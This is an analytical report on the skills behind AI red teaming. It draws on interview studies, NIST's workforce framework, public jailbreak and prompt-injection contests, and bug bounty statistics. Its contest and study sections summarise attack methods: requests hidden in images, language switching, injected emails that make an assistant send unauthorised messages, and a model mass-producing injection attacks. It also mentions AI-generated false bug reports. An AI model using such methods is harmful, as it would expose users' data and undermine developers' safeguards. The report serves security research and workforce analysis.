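Checking for banned words takes patience and some skill with prompts, but almost no knowledge of security. An employer could advertise either this job or the outside firms' job as "AI red teaming", so the number of advertisements that mention it may exaggerate the demand for people who can find security flaws. Ren and colleagues can't show by how much, because they chose people who dealt with harmful AI-generated content and left out testers whose work did not concern harm to users.

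### Does the work need mathematics?

One of Microsoft's eight lessons is "You don't have to compute gradients to break an AI system." A gradient measures how much a model's output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. An attacker can use gradients to adjust an input step by step until the model gives the desired answer. This takes a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model, which most commercial services don't offer.

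Bullwinkel and colleagues found that simple methods often worked as well, and sometimes better. For example, one model that could read images usually refused a written request for help with something illegal, but often complied when the testers put the same request on a picture. They also cite Apruzzese and colleagues, who studied 100 web pages that had apparently got past a phishing detector. The attackers had used tricks like cropping images and stretching logos.

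Microsoft's team published no success rates for either simple or mathematical attacks, so it is hard to know how often the simple ones are enough. The argument is still plausible, because an attacker has no reason to use a difficult method when an easy one works.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives a much more mathematical account of the work, drawn from 22 people who had created or reused collections of attack prompts. All had a background in computer science. Fifteen were PhD students, and only three came from industry.

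Twenty of the participants saw red teaming as a search problem. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, as in the LLaMA models, allows about 10⁴⁵ different ten-token prompts, which is too many to try, so these researchers look for efficient ways to search. They judge a method by the share of its attacks that succeed, how much of the space of possible prompts it covers and how different the successful prompts are from one another, because near-copies of one jailbreak add little.

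Much of the disagreement comes from the two groups' different aims. Somebody who wants to get into a product can stop after finding one way in, but a developer who wants to know how many ways there are, and to check again after every update, needs automated tests and some statistics. The techniques also depend on access to the model. One university researcher in Ren and colleagues' study used optimisation algorithms when they could see inside the model and other techniques when they could not. Mathematics is also essential for a few attacks, such as the one that used algebra to extract a model's final layer.

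Academic careers may also favour the mathematical approach. One participant in the 2026 study, who had a machine learning background, did not much like work on rewriting prompts because it "does not contribute much in terms of technology". The work may have little value as research, but losing customers' data to a rewritten prompt harms a company just as much when the method is unoriginal.

So people who understand models well may still be weak at thinking like an attacker. Nineteen of the 22 participants in Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' study studied single-message attacks, although others pointed out that a model may refuse a blunt request and then comply over a longer conversation. Few of the machine learning practitioners in Grosse and colleagues' survey also knew about security and attacks on models. But Alvarado Garcia and colleagues excluded work on security exploits when they recruited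 participants, so their results can't show how common this weakness is among people who look for security flaws.

### Are language and social knowledge security skills?

Microsoft's team uses PyRIT, its own open-source tool, to generate variations of prompts, run attacks and score the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues still think human testers are crucial, and list subject expertise, cultural competence and emotional intelligence among their contributions. A language model can tell whether an answer contains hate speech, but is less reliable at judging answers about medicine, cybersecurity or chemical weapons.

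Some of the academics agreed. One said that only a professional could judge whether a model's instructions for making poison gas were accurate. Another noted that a jailbreak can produce fictional bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work. Yet none of the 22 had done red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

Bringing in experts is not always enough. A participant in Ren and colleagues' study who worked on an AI therapy product had invited psychologists to help. The psychologists made useful suggestions but did not know how generative AI worked, and users were often confused or dissatisfied when the AI gave them a standard psychological questionnaire.

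The evidence on languages is mixed. One of the academics found that a model could be safe in each language on its own and still fail when a sentence switched between several. Microsoft gave its Phi-3.5 models safety training only in English, then tested them in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The training carried over surprisingly well to the other three languages. All four are major languages with plenty of text online, and Microsoft's team thinks rarer ones need more research.

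Whether such knowledge counts as a security skill depends on what the attack achieves. When Microsoft's testers used a rare language to find internal functions and then stole private data, knowing that language was as much a security skill as knowing Python. The same team also poses as users in distress to see how a chatbot responds to talk of self-harm. This work is important and takes some understanding of psychology, but it doesn't test whether anyone can reach secret data or bypass access rules.

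An employer who puts all of this into one job description is looking for someone who can break into a server, judge medical advice and recognize an insult in Korean. Such people are surely scarce, but a team of specialists could do the same work, and most of them would not need to know much about security.

### Testers whom employers hold back

Even skilled testers may find little if their employer doesn't want bad news. One participant in Ren and colleagues' study helped test weather prediction software. The testers got into its back end and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The company's leaders were furious and told them to stop, because they wanted the defending team to win. Eleven participants said red teaming started only after the software had been built, when serious flaws would be expensive to fix.

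On one government project, a red team of six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. More than half of the people interviewed had been red teaming for less than a year. This staffing is strange for a skill that employers consider scarce and valuable, though perhaps the organisations could not find anyone more experienced.

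Inside knowledge can also make testers less inventive. One participant said that red teamers who know how a model was trained tend to look for flaws along the same lines, and so fall into the developers' "defense trap". If this is common, outside bug hunters may find flaws that equally skilled employees miss. But the participant did not compare the two groups, and outsiders may also waste time on attacks that an employee would know won't work.

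Testing for harmful content also requires endurance, especially when it involves violent or pornographic images. Most of the companies in the study offered no formal psychological support, and some male testers left or moved to other work. Managers then gave more of the pornography testing to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. Such companies could have trouble keeping testers even if many people had the skills.

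### What the US government's list covers

The NICE framework is the US government's catalogue of cybersecurity work. It describes work roles by their tasks and the knowledge and skills those tasks require. It also contains competency areas, which group knowledge and skill statements about one subject, such as cryptography, and can apply to several roles.

NIST, which runs the framework, originally planned its AI Security area as a list about protecting AI. A NIST (2024) poster put the plans under the heading "Cybersecurity of AI systems". The definition in version 2.0.0 of the framework covers securing AI against cyberattacks, containing it, and reducing the threat from malicious AI or malicious users. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, reproduces this definition.

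The emphasis changed in December 2025. NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.1.0* (2025) describes the area as understanding AI systems and using them securely, to get the most benefit at the least risk. It also introduced the area's 90 statements.

| Type of statement | Already in the framework | Newly written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 39 | 31 | 70 |
| Skill | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| Both | 52 | 38 | 90 |

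In all, 58% of the statements came from NIST's existing catalogue. This supports the view that AI security shares a lot with conventional security, but only weakly, because the reused statements may not be the ones that matter for finding flaws.

Knowledge statements also make up 78% of the area's 90 statements, compared with 55% of all the knowledge and skill statements in that version of the framework. Much of what the interviewed practitioners valued, such as a feel for which prompt to try next, is hard to write as a knowledge statement.

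The new description mentions neither testing nor attacking AI systems. In NIST's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Cybersecurity Workforce*, Karen Wetzel, who leads work on the framework, called the area's planned contents "a broad, basic set" of statements. They drew on several sources, including the US Defense Department's cyber workforce framework. NIST intended to cover more specific work, including securing AI, by adding tasks to new or existing roles. The next version, NIST's *NICE Framework Components v2.2.0* (2026), released in April, added a role in supply chain risk but none in testing AI.

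Judging by its description, the AI Security area will be more useful to an employer who wants staff to use AI safely than to one who wants to hire someone to try to break AI systems. A training company could truthfully advertise a course as matching the government's definition of AI security even if its graduates had never looked for a flaw in an AI system.

### Why interviews can't show which skills matter

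In the interviews and Microsoft's account, practitioners repeatedly stress experimenting and knowing how models behave. Microsoft's team and the outside testers in China also stress the system around the model. These skills may be what makes somebody good at finding AI flaws.

But the researchers talked only to people who were already doing the work, not to people who had tried it and failed. Suppose 24 out of 28 successful attackers call themselves persistent. If 24 out of 28 unsuccessful ones would say the same, persistence doesn't explain who succeeds.

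Inie and colleagues wanted to map how people attack models, not to establish what the work requires. They therefore mostly avoided counting participants and recorded methods even if only one person used them. They also asked participants to share their screens and demonstrate an attack, which can reveal things people do but can't explain. But a demonstration can't show whether someone without the same experience would have done just as well.

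People may also give the most credit to whatever they studied. In the 2026 study, participants trained in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, described red teaming as exploration. The two who described it as detecting bad content had worked on language processing, where sorting text into categories is a standard task.

Inie and colleagues cite an experiment by Yu and colleagues that comes closer to a test. Among its 92 participants, those with no special training in computing or language models could still jailbreak language models. Participants who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to succeed more often. Perhaps the knowledge helped, or perhaps people with a talent for jailbreaking had spent more time learning about it. The experiment covered only jailbreaks, which need much less knowledge of software than an attack like EchoLeak. A better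 test would give people from different backgrounds the same systems to attack for the same length of time, and count the flaws each person found.

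## What public contests show about who can find flaws

Public contests come closer to such a test because hundreds or thousands of people attack the same AI systems under the same rules. They are rough experiments, since entrants choose whether to take part and how long to keep trying. Still, they can help show whether newcomers succeed, whether a few people achieve most of the successes, and whether people trained in conventional security do better than others.

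### What the contests asked people to do

About 2,500 people queued before the doors opened for a contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in Las Vegas in August 2023. Entrants had 50 minutes to attempt 21 tasks, according to *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security*. Most tasks involved getting a chatbot to say something false or harmful, for example a wrong sum or an invented ocean. A few were closer to security, such as getting a model to reveal a hidden credit card number. The organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, put the share of submissions accepted at 45%, but their totals give 42%, perhaps because graders had not judged every submission.

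HackAPrompt took place online the same year. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes ten tasks in which entrants tried to make a model print a set phrase or reveal a hidden key.

In Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which began in December 2024, entrants wrote emails meant to make a simulated assistant send a message its user had not asked for. The task resembled the EchoLeak attack on Copilot. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes two phases of the contest, the second with stronger defences.

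In March and April 2025 the company Gray Swan ran a contest on AI agents with simulated tools. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes its 44 scenarios, including one where the agent is a medical clerk that must not show one patient's records to another. That September, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box set 11 tasks, most of them about extracting data from a chatbot. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) analyses the results.

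DEF CON's 2024 contest was unusual because entrants had to write reports. McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues asked them to show that OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, fell short of what its documentation claimed (*To Err is AI*, 2024).

| Contest | Entrants | Prizes | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 2,244 | Three graphics cards worth $4,500 each | Human graders | Graders accepted 42% of submissions |
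| HackAPrompt | Over 2,800 | $37,500 | A program | 8% of practice prompts worked |
| DEF CON 2024 | 495 | $7,400 of a $10,000 pool | A panel of experts | Entrants filed 200 reports |
| LLMail-Inject | 839 | Cash, by score | A program | Under 1% of first-phase emails worked |
| Gray Swan | Almost 2,000 | $171,800 | An AI system, with human experts for appeals | About 3% of attempts worked |
| HackerOne and Hack The Box | 504 | Not stated | A program | 43% of entrants solved at least one task |

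The contests measured different things, so their results don't show which was hardest. Even within one contest, the success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. In the first phase of LLMail-Inject, the assistant tried to send a message in response to about 41,000 of the 371,000 emails, or 11%, but an email counted as a success only if it passed every stage below.

| Stage | Emails left |
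|---|---|
| An entrant submits the email | 371,000 |
| The assistant retrieves it | 362,000 |
| The defences miss it | 180,000 |
| The assistant tries to send a message | 7,200 |
| The message has the right address | 6,100 |
| The message also has the right content | 3,000 |

Only 0.8% of the emails passed every stage. Studies that test only whether a model obeys a hidden instruction may therefore make such attacks look much easier than they are.

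### Beginners and easy tasks

Many people can manage the simplest attacks. In the HackerOne contest, 42% of everyone who registered solved the first task. The figure was 98% among "active" players, but Bozdemir and colleagues counted people as active only if they had solved at least one task, which makes a high figure almost inevitable. The 287 people who solved nothing may have tried and failed or never opened a task.

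Half of those who succeeded solved their first task within about 19 minutes of opening one. The median active player went on to solve ten of the 11 tasks.

Crucible, a free practice site run by the security startup Dreadnode, gives a better estimate of how many people fail. In *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) found that 41% of the 1,674 users who had attempted at least one of 30 challenges involving language models never solved any. Many of these people may have given up early, since the median user made only 18 attempts. Difficulty also varied, with 95% of users succeeding on one popular challenge and 4% on another.

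None of these figures separates beginners from experts. The 2023 DEF CON contest included 220 students from 18 states, but the organisers' slides don't give their results separately. The organisers had earlier tested the format on 30 community college students, but a software bug stopped the grading, according to AI Village's *Generative Red Team Recap*, an account by one of the organisers.

It is also unclear how much the easy successes had to do with security. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses. Here's What They Found* reports that submissions showing faulty maths had the highest success rate at DEF CON in 2023, at 76%. The rate was 61% for geographic misinformation and 45% for legal misinformation. A beginner who gets a chatbot to make a geographic error has found a real weakness, but not one that lets anybody read secret data.

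The easy tasks have probably become harder since then. Entrants solved nine of the ten HackAPrompt tasks within days, though Schulhoff and colleagues had thought their tasks were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. Two years later, in the second phase of LLMail-Inject, no team got past the combined defences when the assistant ran on GPT-4o-mini, which was the stronger of the two models used but a small OpenAI model even at the time.

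### How far a few people pull ahead

At DEF CON in 2023, the three winners produced 58 of the 2,702 accepted submissions, or about 2%. Successes were therefore spread widely, although the top winner had 21 accepted submissions and the average entrant had 1.2.

The format partly explains this, because 50 minutes and 21 tasks limit how far anyone can get ahead. The HackerOne contest had a similar limit, with only 11 tasks. The 72 people who solved all of them were 14% of those who registered and produced about 45% of the solutions. Some of them might have solved many more if there had been more tasks.

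Harder tasks separate people more clearly. In the HackerOne contest, 170 people opened the final task, which combined several obstacles, and 74 solved it. Only one of these 74 had solved fewer than ten tasks in all.

In LLMail-Inject's most demanding scenario, where an attacker's email had to extract a figure from another message, 60% of the teams that attacked GPT-4o-mini beat a filter that looked for suspicious text. Only 17% succeeded when all the defences were combined. These percentages cover only the teams that tried, so the share of all teams was presumably lower.

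Prize money can be more concentrated than successes. One entrant at DEF CON in 2024 won $2,350, almost a third of what the organisers paid out. If each report had one author, at least 295 of the 495 participants filed no report.

Some of this concentration may reflect free time more than talent, and it is hard to tell the two apart from contest results. Crucible's most active user made 37,698 attempts, more than a sixth of the total. The LLMail-Inject teams that got past a language model acting as a guard made about 500 attempts on average before their first success, though the number varied greatly between teams.

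The same problem affects any count of capable people. The contests leave little doubt that thousands of people are willing to attack AI systems, but far fewer seem to succeed against layered defences. More might succeed if the prizes justified another 500 attempts.

### What a security background adds

Most of the contests can't show whether conventional security training helps. Bozdemir and colleagues suggested that slow starters might be newcomers, but their data was anonymised and they didn't know anyone's experience. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* calls the entrants expert red teamers, but its overall figures don't compare people with different training. The Crucible study compared methods of attack, not professions.

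Affiliations give some clues about who wins these contests. The LLMail-Inject paper has sixteen co-authors who submitted prize-winning attacks, and ten of them list Trend Micro or SK Shieldus, both security companies, as their employer. The HackAPrompt paper has four contest winners among its co-authors, all of whom list universities.

Readers can learn little from these lists without knowing the backgrounds of the people who lost, since many of them may also have worked for security companies. Students can have years of hacking experience, and an employee of a security company may have a job that involves no attacking.

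The 2024 DEF CON contest offers more detail, though only about a few people. One participant, a security engineer whom McGregor and colleagues considered typical of the conference's attendees, began by submitting single prompts that got past OLMo's safeguards. The panel rejected them because one failure does not show that a model fails systematically.

The panel then introduced $50 rewards for interesting single examples and $500 rewards for evidence of a systematic flaw. Entrants sent so many single jailbreaks that the panel stopped paying $50 for them at the end of the first day. The engineer was frustrated, but after several conversations with the panel he learned to build a broader case. He won two $500 rewards and a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work, and took home $2,350 in total.

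His security background evidently helped him get past the safeguards, but at first it did not help him prove a pattern. He learned to do that in two days, with experts on hand to explain what they wanted. A bug hunter who gets a form rejection from a company would probably learn more slowly.

Farley, another entrant, describes a similar experience in *GRT2 Review*. Farley asked the panel what a model card was (the document describing a model's purpose and limits) and whether reporting required statistics, then added nine more examples and the percentage of wrong answers to a report. By the end of the day Farley had submitted six reports, and four had already earned rewards.

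People from outside conventional security also did well. McGregor and colleagues describe a policy researcher with experience of testing neural networks who read the model card closely and noticed that it seemed to allow legal advice. OLMo readily gave such advice, some of it wrong, and the organisers changed the model card. In *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, a CSET researcher describes winning the grand prize for the best single submission.

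To succeed in this contest, entrants had to read a document critically and collect evidence, which may favour researchers of any kind. A contest about breaking into the server that runs a model would favour different people. The organiser who wrote AI Village's account thinks doing machine learning security well takes a fair amount of knowledge of both machine learning and security. The group had also announced an annual contest on evading malware detectors, which required both machine learning and reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Participation in that contest was "excellent, but not broad".

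Organisers could learn much more by asking entrants about their training when they register. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a similar survey of 41 participants at a 24-hour university contest. It took about five minutes and asked about their contest experience and use of AI tools.

### Writing prompts and building tools

Mulla and colleagues also compared Crucible users who typed their prompts with those who wrote programs to send them. They could not watch users work, so they inferred which sessions were automated from the timing and content of attempts, using simple rules, a trained classifier and two language models. They then measured how often users eventually solved a challenge with each method.

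| How a user attacked a challenge | Success rate |
|---|---|
| By hand only | 47.6% |
| Partly by hand and partly with a program | 63.1% |
| With a program only | 76.9% |

Users relied at least partly on a program in only 347 cases, about 5% of the total. Their combined success rate was 69.5%.

The comparison doesn't show that teaching an average user to automate would raise their success rate by 20 points. The people who wrote programs may have been more skilled or determined, in which case they might also have done better by hand. The researchers also labelled any session with over 1,000 requests as automated, so the label partly reflects persistence.

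Participants' choice of which challenges to automate also complicates the comparison, since nobody needs a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in two minutes. Mulla and colleagues think this may exaggerate the advantage of automation on the hardest challenges, but the easy challenges should also have raised the success rate for attacks by hand. Automation did better on 25 of the 30 challenges, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the whole gap, although several challenges had only one or two automated solutions.

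Much of the advantage of automated sessions could come from more attempts rather than better prompts. Automated sessions averaged about 472 attempts, while manual ones averaged eight. If every prompt had a 0.2% chance of working, whether a person or a program sent it, eight attempts would give a 1.6% chance of at least one success, and 472 would give a 61% chance.

When people did succeed, they were faster than automation, with a median solution time of 1.5 minutes compared with 11.6. This is consistent with people solving a challenge quickly if they have the right idea and otherwise stopping.

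These results suggest that bug hunters need both a talent for clever prompts and a program that sends variations, records the answers and recognises a success. Many conventional security researchers already do this kind of ordinary programming, and Crucible supplied sample code. Writing such a program has probably become easier since the study, because language models can do much of it.

Contest winners combined the two skills. Some HackAPrompt teams built tools to share prompts and test them in bulk. One successful LLMail-Inject team found an email structure that worked and then had a language model rewrite it. With the right instructions, about one in every 10 to 15 versions got through.

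Attacks are easier to automate in a contest than against a real product. A contest program returns a hidden string or a signal when an attack works. A hunter testing a company's assistant has to decide what would count as a security breach and then write a reliable check for it. A poor check would produce many false reports.

### People and AI systems as attackers

After LLMail-Inject ended, Abdelnabi and colleagues tested whether a model could write the attacks itself. They gave GPT-5.4 successful emails from the second phase and had it sort the techniques into 12 families. The model then wrote 500 new attacks based on these families, of which 18% worked against GPT-5.4-mini and 2% against GPT-5.2.

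Both rates are higher than the 0.8% that people achieved in the first phase, but this does not mean the model was the better attacker. People had to get past defences and produce a message with exactly the right address and content, while the model only had to trigger an unauthorised action. The model also faced different targets and started from techniques that people had discovered.

On the other hand, the model got no feedback and could not revise its failed attempts, while human teams could try hundreds of times. Even a 2% success rate may be enough for an attacker, since a model can write 50 emails in minutes. So the experiment is better evidence that AI can produce known attacks in bulk than that it can replace the people who discover new ones.

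*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* is more suitable for comparing people with AI agents because it tested autonomous agents on the same challenges as the 41 human participants, who had an AI assistant. But this was a general cybersecurity contest, so its scores could not settle who is better at finding flaws in AI systems. A study to test that would give people and agents the same AI products, the same feedback and a similar budget, and would count distinct flaws instead of successful prompts.

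### From a winning prompt to a security flaw

A prompt that succeeds in a contest is often still several steps from exposing a security flaw in a product. Making a chatbot print "I have been PWNED", the target phrase in HackAPrompt, does not give anyone access to anything. The same skill might help someone carry out an attack that does give access, but the contest did not test this.

The number of successful attacks can also greatly exceed the number of flaws. Gray Swan's entrants produced over 62,000 successful attacks, for less than $3 of prize money per attack. Many attacks that worked on one model also worked on others, and some needed only slight changes to serve a new purpose, so a company that received all 62,000 might have far fewer underlying weaknesses to fix.

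Entrants' success in a contest can partly reflect how the organisers set it up, as it did at DEF CON in 2024. While reading reports at the event, the organisers discovered that they had connected OLMo to its safety filter more permissively than they had intended. When the filter detected a harmful request, it prompted the model again with instructions to refuse, but the model could still comply, which made jailbreaks easier.

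Organisers usually design tasks that somebody can solve, because an impossible contest would be dull. They may also help entrants. Microsoft told LLMail-Inject's entrants how the defences worked and which stages each email had passed, and did not penalise failed attempts. Bug hunters testing a real assistant may get no such feedback and may lose their account.

In other ways contests are harder than real work. An entrant has to attack the target the organisers chose, while a bug hunter can ignore a well-defended model and look for a careless mistake in the software around it. Few of these contests would have rewarded anyone for finding the MLflow flaw.

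The people who enter these contests are also unlikely to be typical of security researchers. They have heard about the contest, have the time and probably expect to enjoy it. CyberScoop pointed out after the 2023 event that no industry existed to carry out such tests at scale. Two thousand people willing to spend 50 minutes testing chatbots at a conference don't make up such an industry, since few of them may want to do the work every day or write the reports.

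Recent contests have moved closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists five rounds of a Gray Swan prompt injection contest between January and August 2026, after a first round in late 2025. Entrants tried to make agents leak data, destroy it or spend money without permission. Reflection is also co-sponsoring a three-week Gray Swan bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in products people use. A successful attack on a production harness would be much more likely to require a fix than a chatbot's arithmetic mistake.

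## What bug bounty records show, and how AI-generated reports changed them

Bug bounties pay for flaws in software that people use, so their records avoid some of the problems with contests. A valid report shows that somebody picked a target, found a weakness in it and convinced the people responsible that it mattered. Until recently, a valid report was also fairly good evidence of that person's skill. In 2026, AI tools helped produce so many reports that several programmes stopped paying for them or accepting them.

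### Huntr's ten thousand researchers

Huntr is the main example of a community that a company used to try to fill the gap. Protect AI bought it in August 2023, along with its network of more than ten thousand researchers. Huntr told members that their accounts would move to the new site automatically, and that new rewards would be only for AI and machine learning projects. The ten thousand had therefore signed up to look for flaws in all kinds of open-source software, and many may never have examined an AI project.

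Protect AI tried to redirect them with money and teaching. A flaw that let an attacker read or change a model or its training data could earn up to ten times the usual reward. Huntr also promised a beginner's guide, workshops, and tools based on what members found.

The members needed less retraining than Protect AI had suggested when it spoke of a "critical lack" of AI skills. In Protect AI's 2024 podcast *AI Threat Research*, Marcello Salvati, who checked incoming reports for huntr, estimated that 99% of what was on the site was ordinary web applications and network services. He said there was "almost no difference" for anyone used to bug bounties or web testing.

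His colleague Dan McInerney, who had found the MLflow flaw, took about 30 seconds to explain the machine learning that a newcomer needed. A program takes in a lot of data, trains a model on it and uses the model to make predictions. This involves moving many files around, so uploads and downloads were good places for a bug hunter to look.

Salvati thought security researchers took less interest in AI because they wrongly assumed they needed a serious machine learning background. If he was right, part of the shortage came from a misunderstanding, which Protect AI's own announcement may have encouraged. Both men had a reason to make the work sound easy, because they wanted people to join huntr. But Ayala and Garcia's analysis of huntr's reports supports them, since the five most common types of flaw were all conventional.

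Huntr offered no bounties on models themselves at the time, so its members had little chance to show whether they could attack one. It later set up the programme for flaws in model files that led Mevlüt Akçam to Keras. Huntr may have contributed more by directing capable people to neglected software than by teaching them new skills.

Palo Alto Networks, a large security company, acquired huntr in July 2025. *Reporting New Threats*, part of its product documentation, puts huntr's community at over 16,000 researchers, a figure the company uses to promote a tool that scans models for flaws. If few of the original members left, about 6,000 people have joined since 2023. The company does not say how many of the 16,000 have ever reported a valid flaw.

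HackerOne's figures suggest that the number could be much smaller. Its community has more than two million members, according to Security Boulevard's *Bionic Hackbots Rise, Powerful Partners to Humans* (2025). Its programmes received 92,194 valid reports in the year to June 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). Even if every report came from a different person, fewer than 5% of members found a valid flaw that year, and the real share must be lower because productive hunters send many reports. Applying the same upper limit to huntr gives about 740 people, though a smaller and more specialised community may well be more active.

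Mozilla's 0DIN programme pays for reports of flaws in generative AI models, including jailbreaks, so its records could show more than huntr's about the newer skills. The relevant figure is again the number of people who have had a report accepted.

### What HackerOne's growth figures count

Bozdemir writes in *AI Security Findings Are Growing Faster Than Teams Can Fix Them* that valid reports of AI flaws on HackerOne rose by 210% in a year, and that the number of researchers focused on AI and machine learning doubled. HackerOne (2025) reports that 1,121 customer programmes included AI that year, up 270%.

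Together these figures are more informative than any one of them. The table sets the previous year at 100.

| HackerOne, year to June 2025 | Previous year | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid AI reports | 100 | 310 |
| Programmes that included AI | 100 | 370 |
| Researchers focused on AI | 100 | 200 |
| Valid AI reports per programme | 100 | 84 |
| Valid AI reports per researcher | 100 | 155 |

The number of bug bounty programmes covering AI grew faster than the number of valid AI reports, so the average programme received 16% fewer of these reports than a year before. There may have been too few hunters for all the programmes, or many of the new programmes may have covered a small chatbot with few flaws.

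Valid reports per researcher rose by about 55%, but researchers may not have become more skilful. If a shop adds an AI assistant to its website and puts it in scope for its bug bounty, a hunter who already knew how to attack such assistants can now send a valid report. The same happens when a company starts accepting reports of prompt injection, which it used to reject. Valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% on HackerOne that year, and some of this increase could have come from changes in the rules.

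Better tools, such as programs that send prompts automatically, can have a similar effect. The doubling in researchers suggests that many people can move to AI targets within a year once somebody is willing to pay, although HackerOne does not say how many of them found anything.

Security Boulevard reports that 41% of respondents to HackerOne's 2025 survey already tested AI systems as part of their work. The survey included 1,825 researchers, so this would be roughly 750 people. They chose to answer a survey from a company whose report celebrated hackers who use AI, so they were probably more interested in AI than most researchers.

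The figures in HackerOne's 2026 report do not fit these well. It gives the rise in valid AI reports as 222% over two years. A 210% rise in the first year would take 100 reports to 310, and a 222% rise over both years would take them to 322, which leaves growth of only 4% in the second year. Either growth almost stopped or HackerOne changed how it counts.

HackerOne seems to have changed how it counts AI programmes. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), Kara Sprague, the CEO, says that programmes with AI in scope doubled in two years. Given the 270% rise in the first year, almost half of them would have had to drop AI in the second, which is hard to believe. The likely explanation is that the 1,121 programmes are a broader group than those with AI in scope. *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* (Williams) describes them as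 programmes that had AI in scope or received a valid AI report.

The fastest-growing kinds of report in the 2026 figures were leaks of a system prompt (the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model), up 557%, and misinformation, up 455%. These are not the most alarming kinds. A chatbot's false statement may matter to a company, but few disclosure policies treat it as a security flaw. HackerOne sells AI red teaming and promotes it next to these figures.

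### The programmes that closed or changed

According to Williams, HackerOne received more than 1,100 reports in 2025 from "hackbots", AI agents that look for flaws on their own. Nearly half were valid, and 78% of the valid reports were for cross-site scripting, a conventional web flaw.

A year later, far more people were using AI to look for software flaws. Wordfence, which protects WordPress websites and pays bounties for flaws in WordPress software, began asking researchers in late November 2025 whether they had used AI. The share who said yes rose from 16% in the first full week to about 66% by the spring of 2026, according to *The Increasing Role of AI in Vulnerability Research*. The number of reports had risen by 453% since October.

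AI may not explain all of this growth. If 16% of reports also involved AI in October, then 84 of every 100 reports Wordfence received did not. By the spring, Wordfence was receiving about 553 reports for every 100 it had received in October, and 188 of the 553 did not involve AI. Reports without AI would therefore have more than doubled.

The programme may have attracted more people for other reasons, or some researchers may not have admitted to using AI. Wordfence points out that it pays the same whether or not a researcher used AI, so nobody has a financial reason to lie. Researchers might still worry that a reviewer will take their report less seriously if they disclose it.

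Other programmes changed their rules or closed. The table draws on Jackson's *Bug bounty isn't dead, but the old model is breaking* for the software projects curl and Node.js, Hale's *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (2026) for GitHub, and CSO Online's *Internet Bug Bounty program hits pause on payouts* (2026).

| Programme | Change in 2026 | Main reason |
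|---|---|---|
| curl, a widely used tool for transferring data | Ended payments, still takes reports | A flood of AI-generated reports |
| Internet Bug Bounty, for open-source software | Paused new reports by April | AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them |
| Node.js, software for running web servers | Ended payments, still takes reports | Its funding disappeared |
| Huntr's open-source programme | Closed to new reports on 30 June | To spare maintainers the triage |
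| GitHub, a site that hosts code | Split into a public and a private programme in July | A flood of AI-generated reports |
| Google's open-source programme | Stopped taking product reports on 1 October | Most automated reports were not valid |

The Internet Bug Bounty, funded by several large software companies, had run since 2012 and paid out more than $1.5 million. CSO Online reports that 80% of this went to people who found flaws and 20% towards fixing them. That split made more sense when finding flaws was harder than fixing them.

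Google's pause was narrower than some headlines suggested. The programme still takes reports about the supply chain, the process by which Google builds and distributes its code, according to *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports* (Poireault, 2026). Flaws closely linked to Google's AI products go to its separate AI programme, which stayed open. Google had warned in March about invented and trivial bugs, as Keverenge reports, but it also praised AI for much of that year for finding real ones.

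Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, reports that Google will give an update in the first quarter of 2027. Garland lists Intel and HackerOne among the others that suspended paid programmes. For HackerOne, this seems to mean the Internet Bug Bounty, which it administers, because its customers' programmes paid out more than ever.

### False reports and too many true ones

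Two different problems led to these decisions. One is false reports, which describe flaws that do not exist or that nobody could exploit. They waste the time of whoever checks them, and AI has made them harder to dismiss. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, told Jackson that convincing nonsense is worse than obvious nonsense because somebody has to investigate it.

Unchecked bug reports were a nuisance before people used chatbots to write them. In the 2024 podcast, McInerney warned beginners that 99% of what one popular code scanner flagged was only a warning, and that many people reported these warnings as flaws. AI lets people do this faster and in better prose.

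After Stenberg stopped paying for reports, the false ones largely stopped. But he says that curl now receives "an ever-increasing amount of really good security reports" and that they put his team under serious load.

Good reports can create more work than bad ones. Suppose checking a report takes two hours, and fixing a real flaw takes another ten.

| In one week | Mostly false reports | Mostly valid reports |
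|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 20 | 10 |
| Valid reports | 1 | 8 |
| Hours spent checking | 40 | 20 |
| Hours spent fixing | 10 | 80 |
| Total hours | 50 | 100 |
| Hours that a perfect filter would save | 38 | 4 |

The project in the second column gets half as many reports as the first but has twice as much work. Ending payments, demanding proof or blocking people with a bad record would help the first project a great deal but would hardly help the second.

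Ending payments may not have caused the change at curl. AI models were improving quickly over the same months, so some people who used to send nonsense may have begun to report real flaws. Katie Moussouris, who persuaded Microsoft and the Pentagon to start bug bounties, said in TechFinitive's *Don't panic, says Katie Moussouris* that more of the reports curl receives are now real, but not all of them are very important to the project.

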